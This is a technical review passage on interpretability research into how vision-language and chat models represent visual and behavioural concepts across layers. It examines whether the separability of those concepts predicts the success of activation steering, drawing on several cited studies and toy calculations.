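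To test whether the model uses these representations, Rajaram and colleagues chose 50 random pairs of classes. For each pair, they took a photograph from the first class and added the difference between the two classes' mean activations to every image token. They then asked the model about the photograph, and GPT-4o-mini rated the answers for coherence and for how far they had moved towards the second class.

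The edits changed the answers in predictable ways. Steering a photograph of hay bales towards "pizza" made the model describe a picnic, which kept the outdoor setting. In another example, moderate steering turned two lions into two people in lion costumes, and stronger steering turned them into two people with backpacks.

Steering worked best in the early to middle layers and lost its effect in later layers. The growth of activations with depth is unlikely to explain this, because Rajaram and colleagues tried a range of steering strengths at each layer and compared the trade-offs between steering and coherence. They suggest that the late layers no longer use the image tokens. To check, they set all image-token activations to zero at one layer at a time. Doing this in early layers ruined the model's descriptions, but after layer 12 it had almost no effect on their coherence.

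Coherence is a weak measure here because a fluent description of the wrong picture would also score well. Steering loses its effect in later layers, which is better evidence that attention has already moved the class information to the text tokens. The class can still be read from the image tokens after that point, much as disc colours can still be read in the last layers of Othello-GPT. Steering LLaVA's answer from "yes" to "no" at its last layer did not depend on the image tokens.

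### Features for images and text

Rajaram and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on a mixture of image and text tokens at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. Each autoencoder learned about 32,000 features. These features captured the ImageNet classes well, since a combination of only 20 steered the model about as effectively as the original difference of means.

Human raters then looked at the image patches and text that most strongly activated each feature. They called a feature multimodal if both had the same meaning, for example if it responded to pictures of boots and to the word "boots". The features for images and text were largely separate, but the proportion of multimodal ones rose in later layers. With only 25 autoencoder features per layer, each proportion has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points, so the overall trend is more reliable than the proportion at any one layer.

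A larger analysis supports the trend in LLaVA but not in a newer model. Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, divided the activations at each layer into 8,192 neighbourhoods and counted the mixed ones, in which neither images nor text made up 80 per cent of the tokens. LLaVA-1.5 had no mixed neighbourhoods at layer 8, 55 at layer 16 and 472 at layer 29. Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers, had 464 at layer 9, 61 at layer 18 and 128 at layer 27.

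Kachko and colleagues attribute the difference to how images enter the models. LLaVA receives image tokens only at the input, while Qwen3-VL also adds features from several depths of its image encoder to early layers of the language model. Overlap therefore does not increase with depth in all multimodal models. Even in LLaVA, one modality dominated about 94 per cent of the neighbourhoods at layer 29.

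### When a plot shows modality instead of the concept

CLIP and similar encoders learn to place a picture near its caption, but Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* that pictures and captions still occupy separate cones. Two unrelated pictures tend to be closer together than a picture and a text, which can mislead anyone who plots images and text together.

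The same gap exists where image tokens enter a language model. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, compared image and caption tokens just before the first layer. The average cosine similarity was 0.21 within a modality and 0.02 across modalities. In every model they tested, a linear probe separated held-out image tokens from text tokens without error.

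An invented example shows how this affects a PCA projection. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of photographs and captions, half about dogs and half about cats. The means for photographs and captions are 10 apart in one direction, and the means for dogs and cats are 2 apart in another. A gap of size g between two equal groups adds g²/4 to the variance, so modality contributes 25 and animal type contributes 1. PCA will put modality first, and a two-dimensional plot will leave out animal type if any unrelated direction has a variance above 1.

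An unbalanced dataset is worse because modality can be mistaken for the concept. If 90 per cent of the dog examples are photographs and 90 per cent of the cat examples are captions, dogs and cats will appear to form two fairly clean clusters, and a probe that detects only modality will be 90 per cent accurate. The difference between the dog and cat means will have a component of 8 along the modality direction and only 2 along the direction that distinguishes the animals. A steering vector made from this difference would mostly push text towards images.

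Researchers can avoid the problem by balancing the dataset, or by training a probe on pictures and testing it on text. Subtracting each modality's mean helps but may not be enough. According to *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026), the difference in means explains most of the separation between image and text embeddings, but the two distributions also differ in other ways.

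The modality gap changes with depth, so comparisons between layers need particular care. In *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same data but fed images into them in different ways. When image tokens entered with the text, as in LLaVA, image and text representations began apart in PCA plots and merged by the final layers. When the models received visual features separately at each layer, the two groups stayed apart. In a plot that mixes image and text inputs, a concept could therefore seem to emerge in late layers only because modality had stopped dominating the variance. The yes/no plots for LLaVA do not have this problem, since every point comes from the token just before the answer.

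A feature can be active for only one modality without having a direction specific to that modality. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the embeddings and found that most features were active almost exclusively for images or for text, but many of these features had directions that were nearly useless for telling the two apart. An autoencoder keeps only the features with the highest scores for each input, so a slight difference in scores between modalities can make a feature active for one and inactive for the other. Some of the features that looked specific to images in LLaVA-Next may likewise have directions that carry meaning for text.

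### Steering vectors from text alone

If images and text share directions, a vector computed from text should change how a model handles a picture. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* tests this with PaliGemma2, in versions with 3 and 10 billion parameters, and Idefics3-8B. Each of these began as a text-only language model, and the researchers computed their vectors from that original model. For concepts such as spatial relationships and counting, they wrote sentences that each contained an anchor word for the concept, and made a vector in three ways:

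- **Sparse autoencoder features.** They found the features that the anchor words activated most, had another language model discard the irrelevant ones, and averaged the directions of the rest. Fewer than ten features per layer matched each concept.
- **Mean shift.** They took the mean activation for the anchor words and subtracted the mean for the other words in the same sentences.
- **Linear probe.** They trained a probe on the PCA-reduced activations and converted its direction back to the full space.

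They chose the layer and steering strength by trying combinations on at least 500 training questions from the visual benchmark CV-Bench. They searched layers 5 to 20 in PaliGemma2-3B and Idefics3, and layers 15 to 30 in PaliGemma2-10B. Earlier tests indicated that the models take in most of the image in these layers. For spatial relationships in PaliGemma2-3B, the best setting was layer 5 at a strength of 1, which were the earliest layer and highest strength tried, so a better setting may lie outside the search range.

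Mean shift gave the largest gains on spatial relationships:

| Model | No steering (%) | Text tokens steered (%) | Image tokens steered (%) | Both steered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 80.7 |

The largest gain was 7.3 points, or 11 of the 150 test questions. For counting, the largest gain was 3.3 points, or five questions, which could easily be chance. Written instructions to attend to the relevant property changed accuracy by −2 to +2 points.

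The researchers then applied the vectors to other datasets without choosing a new layer or strength. Mean shift improved accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 6.0 for autoencoder features, 3.9 for the probe and 1.0 for written instructions. One result on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated pictures of simple objects, raises the averages considerably. Mean shift increased Idefics3's counting accuracy there from 59.8 to 94.0 per cent. But it added only 2 points on Super-CLEVR, a harder related dataset, and at most 1.3 on CV-Bench. All three kinds of vector added at least 24 points on CLEVR, so they may have corrected a problem specific to that dataset instead of improving counting in general.

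Successful transfer from text is only limited evidence of shared directions. A text-derived vector s can work if it has a large enough positive component along w, the direction that the later layers use to detect the concept, even if s and w differ considerably. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. A cosine of 0.2 between s and w would therefore be strong evidence of a connection, but 96 per cent of the squared length of s would still come from its component orthogonal to w.

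The table also shows that most of the benefit came from steering text tokens. This is evidence that the models kept their text directions through multimodal training, and that strengthening the idea of spatial relationships in the question helps them answer it. Steering the image tokens alone changed accuracy by between −0.7 and +3.3 points, so the results are not evidence that image tokens use the same directions.

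In a simpler and more direct test, the researchers gave PaliGemma2-10B a plain yellow-orange image and added a "red" feature from the text-only model to the image tokens at layer 20. As they increased the feature's strength, the most likely answer changed to "orange" and then to "red". If the feature only promoted the word "red", the answer probably would not have passed through "orange", although the original colour was already close to orange.

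Rajaram and colleagues found no such transfer for object classes in LLaVA-Next. They made steering vectors from the names of ImageNet classes, using either the unembedding or the model's activations when it read the names as text. When they added these vectors to the image tokens, neither kind steered better than random vectors, and both did far worse than vectors made from photographs. They point out that text features become more common in late layers, where the model no longer uses the image tokens.

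Differences between the two experiments may explain their apparently conflicting results. Replacing a chicken with a pizza requires much more specific visual information than shifting a colour or drawing attention to positions. The models also differ, and Rajaram and colleagues steered only image tokens, for which the gains on spatial relationships were also small. Image and text directions probably overlap enough for some broad properties to transfer, but not enough for a class name to replace a photograph.

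### Depths in newer models

Probes of newer models suggest that the depth at which a visual concept becomes separable depends on how much processing the concept requires. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to make street scenes that differed in only one respect. They trained probes at every layer of the image encoder and language model in several small models, including Qwen3-VL-2B, InternVL3.5-2B and Ovis2.5-2B. They report accuracy on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 per cent is perfect.

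Probes could detect pedestrians up to 20 metres away almost perfectly by the middle to late layers of the image encoder, which feeds the language model. Probes for the number of pedestrians became accurate later. In Ovis2.5, their accuracy at 10 metres rose from 67.6 per cent at layer 12 of the language model to 87.8 per cent at layer 16, then levelled off. Accuracy rose most sharply for which of a truck's indicator lights was on, jumping at short distances from roughly 10 to 90 per cent within one or two middle layers. A pedestrian's walking direction never became clearly separable in the language model.

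These jumps may partly reflect the model's answer rather than the image. The probes combined the average image token with the last token of a question about the same property, such as "Which of the truck's blinkers is on?" Once the model has computed "left" or "right", a probe can detect that word at the last token.

Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, probed image tokens and question tokens separately in Qwen3-VL-8B, using diagrams of shapes connected by arrows. Probes for a shape's colour and for the number of shapes became accurate in the image encoder, and their accuracy at the image tokens hardly changed through the language model. At the question tokens, accuracy for most properties rose sharply where the question named the relevant shape or arrow. Information about the picture can therefore be available at the image tokens from the start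 of the language model and still have to build up layer by layer at the question tokens.

The model did not always use information that was linearly decodable. The direction of an arrow could be decoded this way, but the model answered questions about it correctly only 53.9 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent.

Other probes peak in the middle layers of the language model. *CLOSE* (2026) covers object hallucinations, in which a model mentions an object that is not in the image. *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses probes to classify questions into seven types of visual reasoning. Their accuracy was below 40 per cent in the first 12 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B and peaked at 99.4 per cent at layer 21, which was also the best layer for steering among those tested. Because the type of task depends partly on the question, this peak does not reflect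 image content alone.

*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports a much later peak for objects and materials in photographs, using Llama-3.2-11B-Vision.

| Source | Model | Concept | Depth of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CLOSE* | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object hallucination | 47% |
| *CLOSE* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Object hallucination | 64% |
| *CLOSE* | Qwen3-VL-8B | Object hallucination | 53% |
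| *CLOSE* | Qwen3.5-9B | Object hallucination | 41% |
| *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* | Qwen3-VL-8B | Type of visual reasoning | 58% |
| Goldberg and colleagues | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | Objects and materials | Most often 78–90% |

Some of these peaks are shallow. The hallucination detector in *CLOSE* works almost equally well with any layer between 40 and 60 per cent of the way through the model. Its score falls by at most 0.004 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Qwen3-VL, using a layer in the last third lowers the score by up to 0.008, and using one in the first third lowers it by up to 0.025.

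The late peak in Llama may be due to its design or to the method. Llama-3.2-Vision passes image features to its language model through separate attention layers instead of placing image tokens in the text sequence, so its layers are hard to compare with LLaVA's. Goldberg and colleagues relied on the few tokens that respond most strongly to a concept. On COCO photographs, this gave an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for the average of all tokens and 0.36 for the last token. An average can hide a small object that is obvious in a few patches, so the peak may fall at a different layer when probes use averages.

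The best layer for steering also varies by concept. In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) computed vectors from pairs of images with and without a concept. They recorded the layer at which adding each vector brought the output closest to that concept. In two sizes of Gemma 3, steering worked best in the middle layers for emotions and in late layers for abstract concepts such as justice. No particular depth worked best for visual styles, and steering toward physical objects peaked once in the middle layers and again at the end.

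Deng and colleagues interpret the late peak for abstract concepts as a sign that the model assembles them just before it produces text. But a vector added near the last layer can also make a concept's name more likely directly through the unembedding, regardless of how the model has processed the image. The same objection applies to the second peak for objects. The pattern was similar in the 4- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 but varied considerably in other model families, so even for the same type of concept, the best layer in one family is a poor guide to the best layer in another.

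## Whether separability predicts successful steering

Finding a good layer and strength for steering takes many trial runs, whereas measuring separability takes only a set of labelled activations. If better-separated concepts were easier to steer, researchers could tell in advance which concepts and layers were worth trying. Experiments on dozens of datasets support this link, but only for measures that compare the distance between two groups of activations with the spread within each group. Whether a flat boundary can separate the groups predicts almost nothing about how well steering will work.

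### Steerability as a slope

Daniel Tan and colleagues introduced the usual measure of how well steering works in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used multiple-choice questions with one answer that shows the behaviour (the wanted answer) and one that doesn't. For each question they computed

m = logit(wanted answer) − logit(unwanted answer)

at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the results. Steerability is the slope of that line. If m rises from −1 without steering to 1 at a strength of 1, and the other points lie on the same line, steerability is 2. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour. A model that already shows the behaviour gets no credit for it, because only the change counts.

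Tan and colleagues measured steerability on 40 datasets, mostly about personality and opinions, in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen1.5-14B-Chat. Steerability varied widely between datasets and between questions in the same dataset. In several datasets, almost half the questions were "anti-steerable", meaning their slope was negative. Datasets that were hard to steer often had two clusters of questions, sometimes with slopes of opposite sign.

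Some of this variation came from the answer format. The training examples were balanced between "A" and "B" and between "Yes" and "No", but the models were still easier to steer towards one letter or word than the other. The favoured letter differed between datasets. This bias explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but in others most of the variation remained unexplained.

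The datasets that were easy to steer in Llama were mostly easy to steer in Qwen too (rank correlation 0.77). Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. If so, a dataset's activations may help predict how well steering will work on it.

### Four measures of separation in six models

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested whether separability predicts steerability on 38 datasets: 26 about personas, 7 about safety and 5 about truth. At each layer of six chat models, they used half of each dataset to compute a difference-of-means vector and measure separation, and the other half to measure steerability.

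The signal-to-noise ratio here is the squared distance between the two class means, divided by the within-class variance summed over all dimensions. Each pair of examples used to compute the steering vector gives one difference between activations, and alignment is the average cosine between these differences and the vector. The third measure is manifold capacity, which Chun and colleagues used to follow a model's reasoning. The fourth, intrinsic dimension, estimates how many dimensions the pairs' differences vary in.

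| Correlation with steerability | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Alignment | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

These correlations pool all datasets and layers, so Bhattarai and Alhanai also removed the average differences between datasets. The correlation for the signal-to-noise ratio was then 0.74, so for a given dataset, steering tended to work best at the layers with the clearest separation. This is the most direct support so far for Khayatan and colleagues' suggestion that steering works better in LLaVA's late layers because "yes" and "no" are better separated there, although Bhattarai and Alhanai did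 not test LLaVA. When they removed the average differences between layers instead, the correlation was also 0.74. The rank correlations were 0.56 with dataset differences removed and 0.72 with layer differences removed, so by this measure separation was a better guide to the choice of dataset than to the choice of layer.

The best layers for steering were not all in the middle:

| Model | Layers | Layer with the highest average steerability | Depth | Layer where the signal-to-noise ratio best predicts steerability |
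|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 25 | 63% | 38 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 34 | 94% | 23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 44 | 92% | 40 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 18 | 53% | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 41% | 15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 12 | 43% | 11 |

Four of the six peaks lie in the middle third, and the other two lie near the end. Both Llama models peak at about the same depth as Llama 2. The last column shows the layer where the ratio best distinguishes datasets that steer well from those that steer badly. The ratio itself may be highest at a different layer.

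The correlations may partly reflect the strength of the steering rather than the quality of its direction. Steerability is the change in m per multiple of the steering vector, so doubling the vector's length will roughly double the slope if the model responds in proportion. The signal-to-noise ratio also rises with the vector's length. Length alone cannot explain the results, because on the persona datasets the squared distance between the means had almost no correlation with steerability in the Llama models (−0.03 and 0.12), while the full ratio had correlations of 0.70 and 0.65. But length relative to the normal spread of activations, which the ratio measures, might explain them. Some poorly separated concepts may just need a higher steering strength.

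### Separation along the steering vector

Counting the questions for which steering moves m in the wrong direction largely avoids this problem. If a vector lowers m for some question, a longer version will usually lower it further. Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, uses both this count and the average effect of steering. It covers 36 of the persona datasets, all at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat.

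Braun projected the activations onto the line through the two class means. The steering vector moves activations in the direction of this line. The discriminability index d′ is the distance between the projected means divided by the typical standard deviation within a class. In datasets where steering worked well, the two classes formed separate peaks on the line, while in datasets where it worked badly, they overlapped. Across the 36 datasets, those with a higher d′ tended to have larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable questions, as did those where the pairs' differences aligned more closely with the steering vector.

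Braun also projected the activations onto directions from two trained classifiers, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, which accounts for the spread within each class as well as the means. But along these directions the classes overlapped very little or not at all, even in datasets that steered badly, so a flat boundary existed whether or not steering worked.

This result was almost inevitable, because the projections used the same 1,000 activations each classifier was trained on, and a hyperplane in 4,096 dimensions can fit almost any labels for so few points. Testing on held-out activations would show whether the poorly steerable behaviours are linearly separable beyond the training data. The gap between the classes tended to be narrower for those behaviours, but the thesis's conclusion that separation predicts reliability under any linear projection is too strong, because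 the d′ values from linear discriminant analysis did not correlate significantly with those along the difference of means.

Raising agreement among the training examples did not make steering more reliable. Braun tried six other kinds of training prompt, some of which began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, or with examples of it. With some of these, the pairs' differences agreed so well that ten pairs gave a nearly stable vector in most datasets. But no kind of prompt clearly steered better than the others, and with every kind, steering moved between 29 and 43 per cent of test questions the wrong way. Opposite instructions can make activations easy to separate just because the instructions differ. The test questions always had the original format, which may have put the new vectors at a disadvantage. Even so, high separability seems more useful as a sign that a concept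 steers well than as something to optimise.

### How the difference of means can miss

In the toy dataset from the opening section, a steering vector computed from 100 points per class is typically 45 degrees off target, although the classes are perfectly separable. The mean of each class has a random error of 10/√100 = 1 on each unrelated axis, so the steering vector, which is the difference between the two means, has an error of √2 on each. In about one sample in twenty, the vector is more than 60 degrees off target.

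The value of d′ is 20 along the class axis, which a trained probe can find, but only about 0.2 for new points along this typical steering vector. The Llama datasets showed the same pattern, with a classifier separating the classes cleanly where the difference of means did not.

The error does no harm if the later layers use only the class axis. But suppose that m is the sum of an activation's coordinates on the class axis and one of the unrelated axes. Steerability is then 2 plus an error with a standard deviation of 1.41. It is negative in about 8 per cent of samples, and in those samples the vector would steer every input the wrong way.

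The same calculation works in any number of dimensions. Let R be the signal-to-noise ratio computed with the true class means, and let n be the number of independent examples in each class. The random error in the difference of means has an expected squared length equal to the total variance of the two classes divided by n. The angle θ between the estimated vector and the true one is therefore given roughly by

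cos²θ = nR / (nR + 1)

In the toy dataset, R is 4/400 = 0.01 even though a boundary separates the classes perfectly, because R includes variance in every direction, including directions a probe doesn't have to use.

The formula also helps explain the results of a simulation by Bhattarai and Alhanai. They built artificial activations from many overlapping features, including the concept, and compared the difference-of-means vector with the concept's true direction. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the vector and the true direction. It was only weakly related to the number of active features (−0.33) and unrelated to how much the features overlapped (−0.01). They suggest that separation predicts steerability because it indicates how closely the vector matches the concept's direction. But every simulated dataset had 400 pairs, and with n fixed,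 a higher ratio almost automatically leads to a smaller angle.

Where the classes don't differ at all in the model, R is zero and the difference of means is only noise. *IDEEA* (2026), a paper on a method for steering individual attention heads, warns that steering heads where a probe is at chance harms the model without producing the intended change. A common precaution is to steer only the heads with the most accurate probes.

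### Averages of unlike differences

Random error is probably not the main reason why real steering vectors fail. In Braun's experiments, the vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs for most datasets. The 150 pairs were among the 500, which inflates the figure, but correcting for the overlap lowers it only to about 0.93. More data would therefore do little to improve steering on most of the datasets where it works badly.

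A difference of means can be an accurate average and still be far from the difference between the examples in any one pair. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset differ by (1, 3) and the other half by (1, −3). The mean difference is (1, 0) however many pairs there are, and its cosine with each pair's difference is only 0.32. If the model also relies on the second coordinate, but in opposite ways for questions from the two halves, adding (1, 0) leaves out most of what would change its answer.

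Braun's measurements point to this kind of disagreement. In the most steerable datasets, a typical pair's difference was about twice as long as the mean difference, and in the least steerable ones it was more than four times as long. The differences within a dataset had fairly similar lengths, so they must have pointed in different directions and partly cancelled to give such a short mean. Ratios of two and four correspond to average cosines of about 0.5 and 0.25 between a pair's difference and the mean.

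The answer letters probably cause some of the disagreement, because balancing them removes the difference between "A" and "B" from the mean but not from the individual pairs. A low alignment score may therefore mean only that the difference in behaviour is small compared with the difference between the letters, and the behaviour may still have a direction.

### When distance predicts nothing

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found almost no correlation (−0.045) between the separation of a behaviour's positive and negative examples and the success of steering towards that behaviour. The study steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to impressions of Marie Curie. It measured success as the average score that GPT-4.1 gave the steered answers for showing the behaviour.

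Bas and Novak describe their measure of separation as the mean difference between activations in one place and as a difference in trait scores in another. They did not divide it by the spread within the groups in either case. For activations, a raw distance is misleading because it includes random error. In the toy dataset, the means are typically 2.8 apart with 100 examples per class and 2.0 apart with 10,000, so the smaller sample looks better separated although its vector is worse. Bas and Novak saw this pattern too, with the distance shrinking and steering improving as they added training examples.

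Their outcome also differs from steerability, because a behaviour the model shows without steering can get a high score even if steering adds nothing. The result therefore doesn't contradict the strong correlations for the signal-to-noise ratio. In the same Llama model, Bhattarai and Alhanai likewise found almost no linear correlation with raw squared distance on the persona datasets. The rank correlations, −0.12 in one study and 0.49 in the other, are harder to reconcile.

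Steering success depended heavily on the kind of behaviour. For personality traits, steered answers scored 90.8 out of 100, slightly above the 87.9 for a written instruction to the same model. For public figures, steering scored only 51.4, compared with 89.1 for the instruction. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can strengthen a disposition the model already has but cannot supply the facts needed to impersonate someone. Measuring separability would not reveal this limit, since activations for Marie Curie and Albert Einstein could be far apart even if the difference between them contained neither biography.

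### The cylindrical representation hypothesis

Even in the six datasets that Braun found easiest to steer, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on between 9.5 and 22.5 per cent of questions. This should not happen if the later layers' response to a concept depended on one fixed direction, because adding the same vector changes every activation's score along that direction by the same amount. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that the best direction differs from one input to the next.

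One account keeps the idea that concepts are directions but drops the assumption that independent concepts can be at right angles. If a model has more concepts than dimensions, their directions cannot all be at right angles, so changing one concept disturbs others. For a given input, the difference between the model's activation and the one it would need to express the concept fluently is a sum of many overlapping concept directions. This difference is the axis of an imaginary cylinder.

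A steering vector made from other inputs rarely points exactly along the axis. Gao and colleagues split such a vector into a part along the axis, a part in a plane perpendicular to it, and a small remainder. The part along the axis moves the output towards the target concept. The part in the plane helps if it points into a "sensitive sector", where the target concept outweighs the others. Otherwise, it delays or suppresses the target concept.

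The axis is enough to calculate the length of the part in the plane but not the position of the sensitive sector, because different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same axis. If three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, the difference (1, 1) may consist of one unit each of the first two, or of √2 units of the third alone. The same push off the axis could favour the target concept in one mixture and a competitor in the other.

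On this account, separability reflects the push along the axis but not the sector, so Gao and colleagues expect alignment to be the better predictor of steering. In the six models that Bhattarai and Alhanai tested, the two predicted steering almost equally well. The signal-to-noise ratio had the higher linear correlation in five models, while alignment had the higher rank correlation in all six, by at most 0.05.

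### Evidence for the cylinder

Gao and colleagues looked for the cylinder in Gemma-2B-IT. In one example, a user asks for help with a crossword and the target concept is C/C++ programming syntax. They trained vectors of 20 lengths to make the model give an answer containing the concept instead of its original answer. They ran PCA on these vectors, took the first component as the axis and the next two as the plane, and tested vectors all around the axis. On one side of the plane the answer soon turned to data types, while on the other it stayed with crosswords for longer. These two sides kept roughly the same positions as the push along the axis grew.

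The training loss, which is low when the model favours the target answer, varied by 0.51 around the plane but only 0.07 around a random plane. It varied by 6.05 along the axis, about twelve times as much as around the plane.

Three further tests used 100 concepts, several ways of making the steering vector, and two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama 2 7B Chat. Shrinking the part of the vector that was not along the input's own axis made the concept appear only at higher strengths but kept the text coherent for longer. Gao (2026), in the conference slides *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, summarises this as a trade-off in which steering purely along the axis gives the most stable output.

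The next test concerned the angle θ between the steering vector and the axis. With some added assumptions, the hypothesis predicts that steerability is proportional to a power of sin θ times a power of cos θ. The fit was best for one particular total of the two powers, as predicted. This is weak support, because the powers were free to vary and the formula gives zero steerability when the vector points exactly along the axis, which is supposed to be the ideal direction.

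In the last test, Gao and colleagues compared pairs of inputs under the same steering vector. The similarity of two inputs' axes was almost uncorrelated with how close they were in the steering strength at which the concept first appeared (−0.034 in Gemma and 0.019 at one layer of the larger Qwen2.5-14B). They take this as evidence that the sensitive sector cannot be predicted from the axis.

### The reply from a single direction

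Most of these results would also appear if the model read the concept along one fixed direction w. Suppose that an input's axis is not parallel to w. Let q be the length of the part of w that lies in the plane, r the length of the part of the steering vector that lies there, and φ the angle between them. The steering vector s then changes the score by

w·s = (effect of the part along the axis) + rq cos φ

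The second term is positive on one half of the circle and negative on the other. These halves stay in place no matter how far the vector moves the activation along the axis, so one direction is enough to produce stable sensitive and insensitive sectors.

The other evidence has similar explanations. Shrinking one part of a vector shortens the whole vector, which would be expected to delay both its effect and its damage to the text. Two inputs with similar axes can need different strengths because they start at different distances from the boundary. In PCA, the first component accounted for 79 per cent of the variance among the trained vectors. This fits a single dominant direction, but training started from scaled copies of one vector, which favours this result.

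Anti-steerable inputs are the hardest part for this view to explain. Its best explanation is that the vector also changes something other than the concept, such as the preference for a letter. Suppose that at a strength of 1 a vector raises m by 0.5 through the concept and raises the logit of "A" by 1 relative to "B". Questions where "A" is the wanted answer then have a slope of 1.5, and those where "B" is wanted have a slope of −0.5. If the two kinds of question are equally common, average steerability is positive, but half the questions move the wrong way. The slopes form two clusters, like those that Tan and colleagues found. The letter effect could arise in later layers even if the training examples were perfectly balanced. This explanation works for datasets where the answer format accounts for most of the variation, but many datasets are not like that.

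Measuring the model's response to each input separately would test the two views more directly. For a small push, the slope for one question is g·s, where g is the gradient of m with respect to that question's activation. If the gradients for different questions are nearly parallel once we account for the answer format, a single better vector should fix most failures. If they point in widely different directions, no fixed vector can work on every input, however well the two classes separate.
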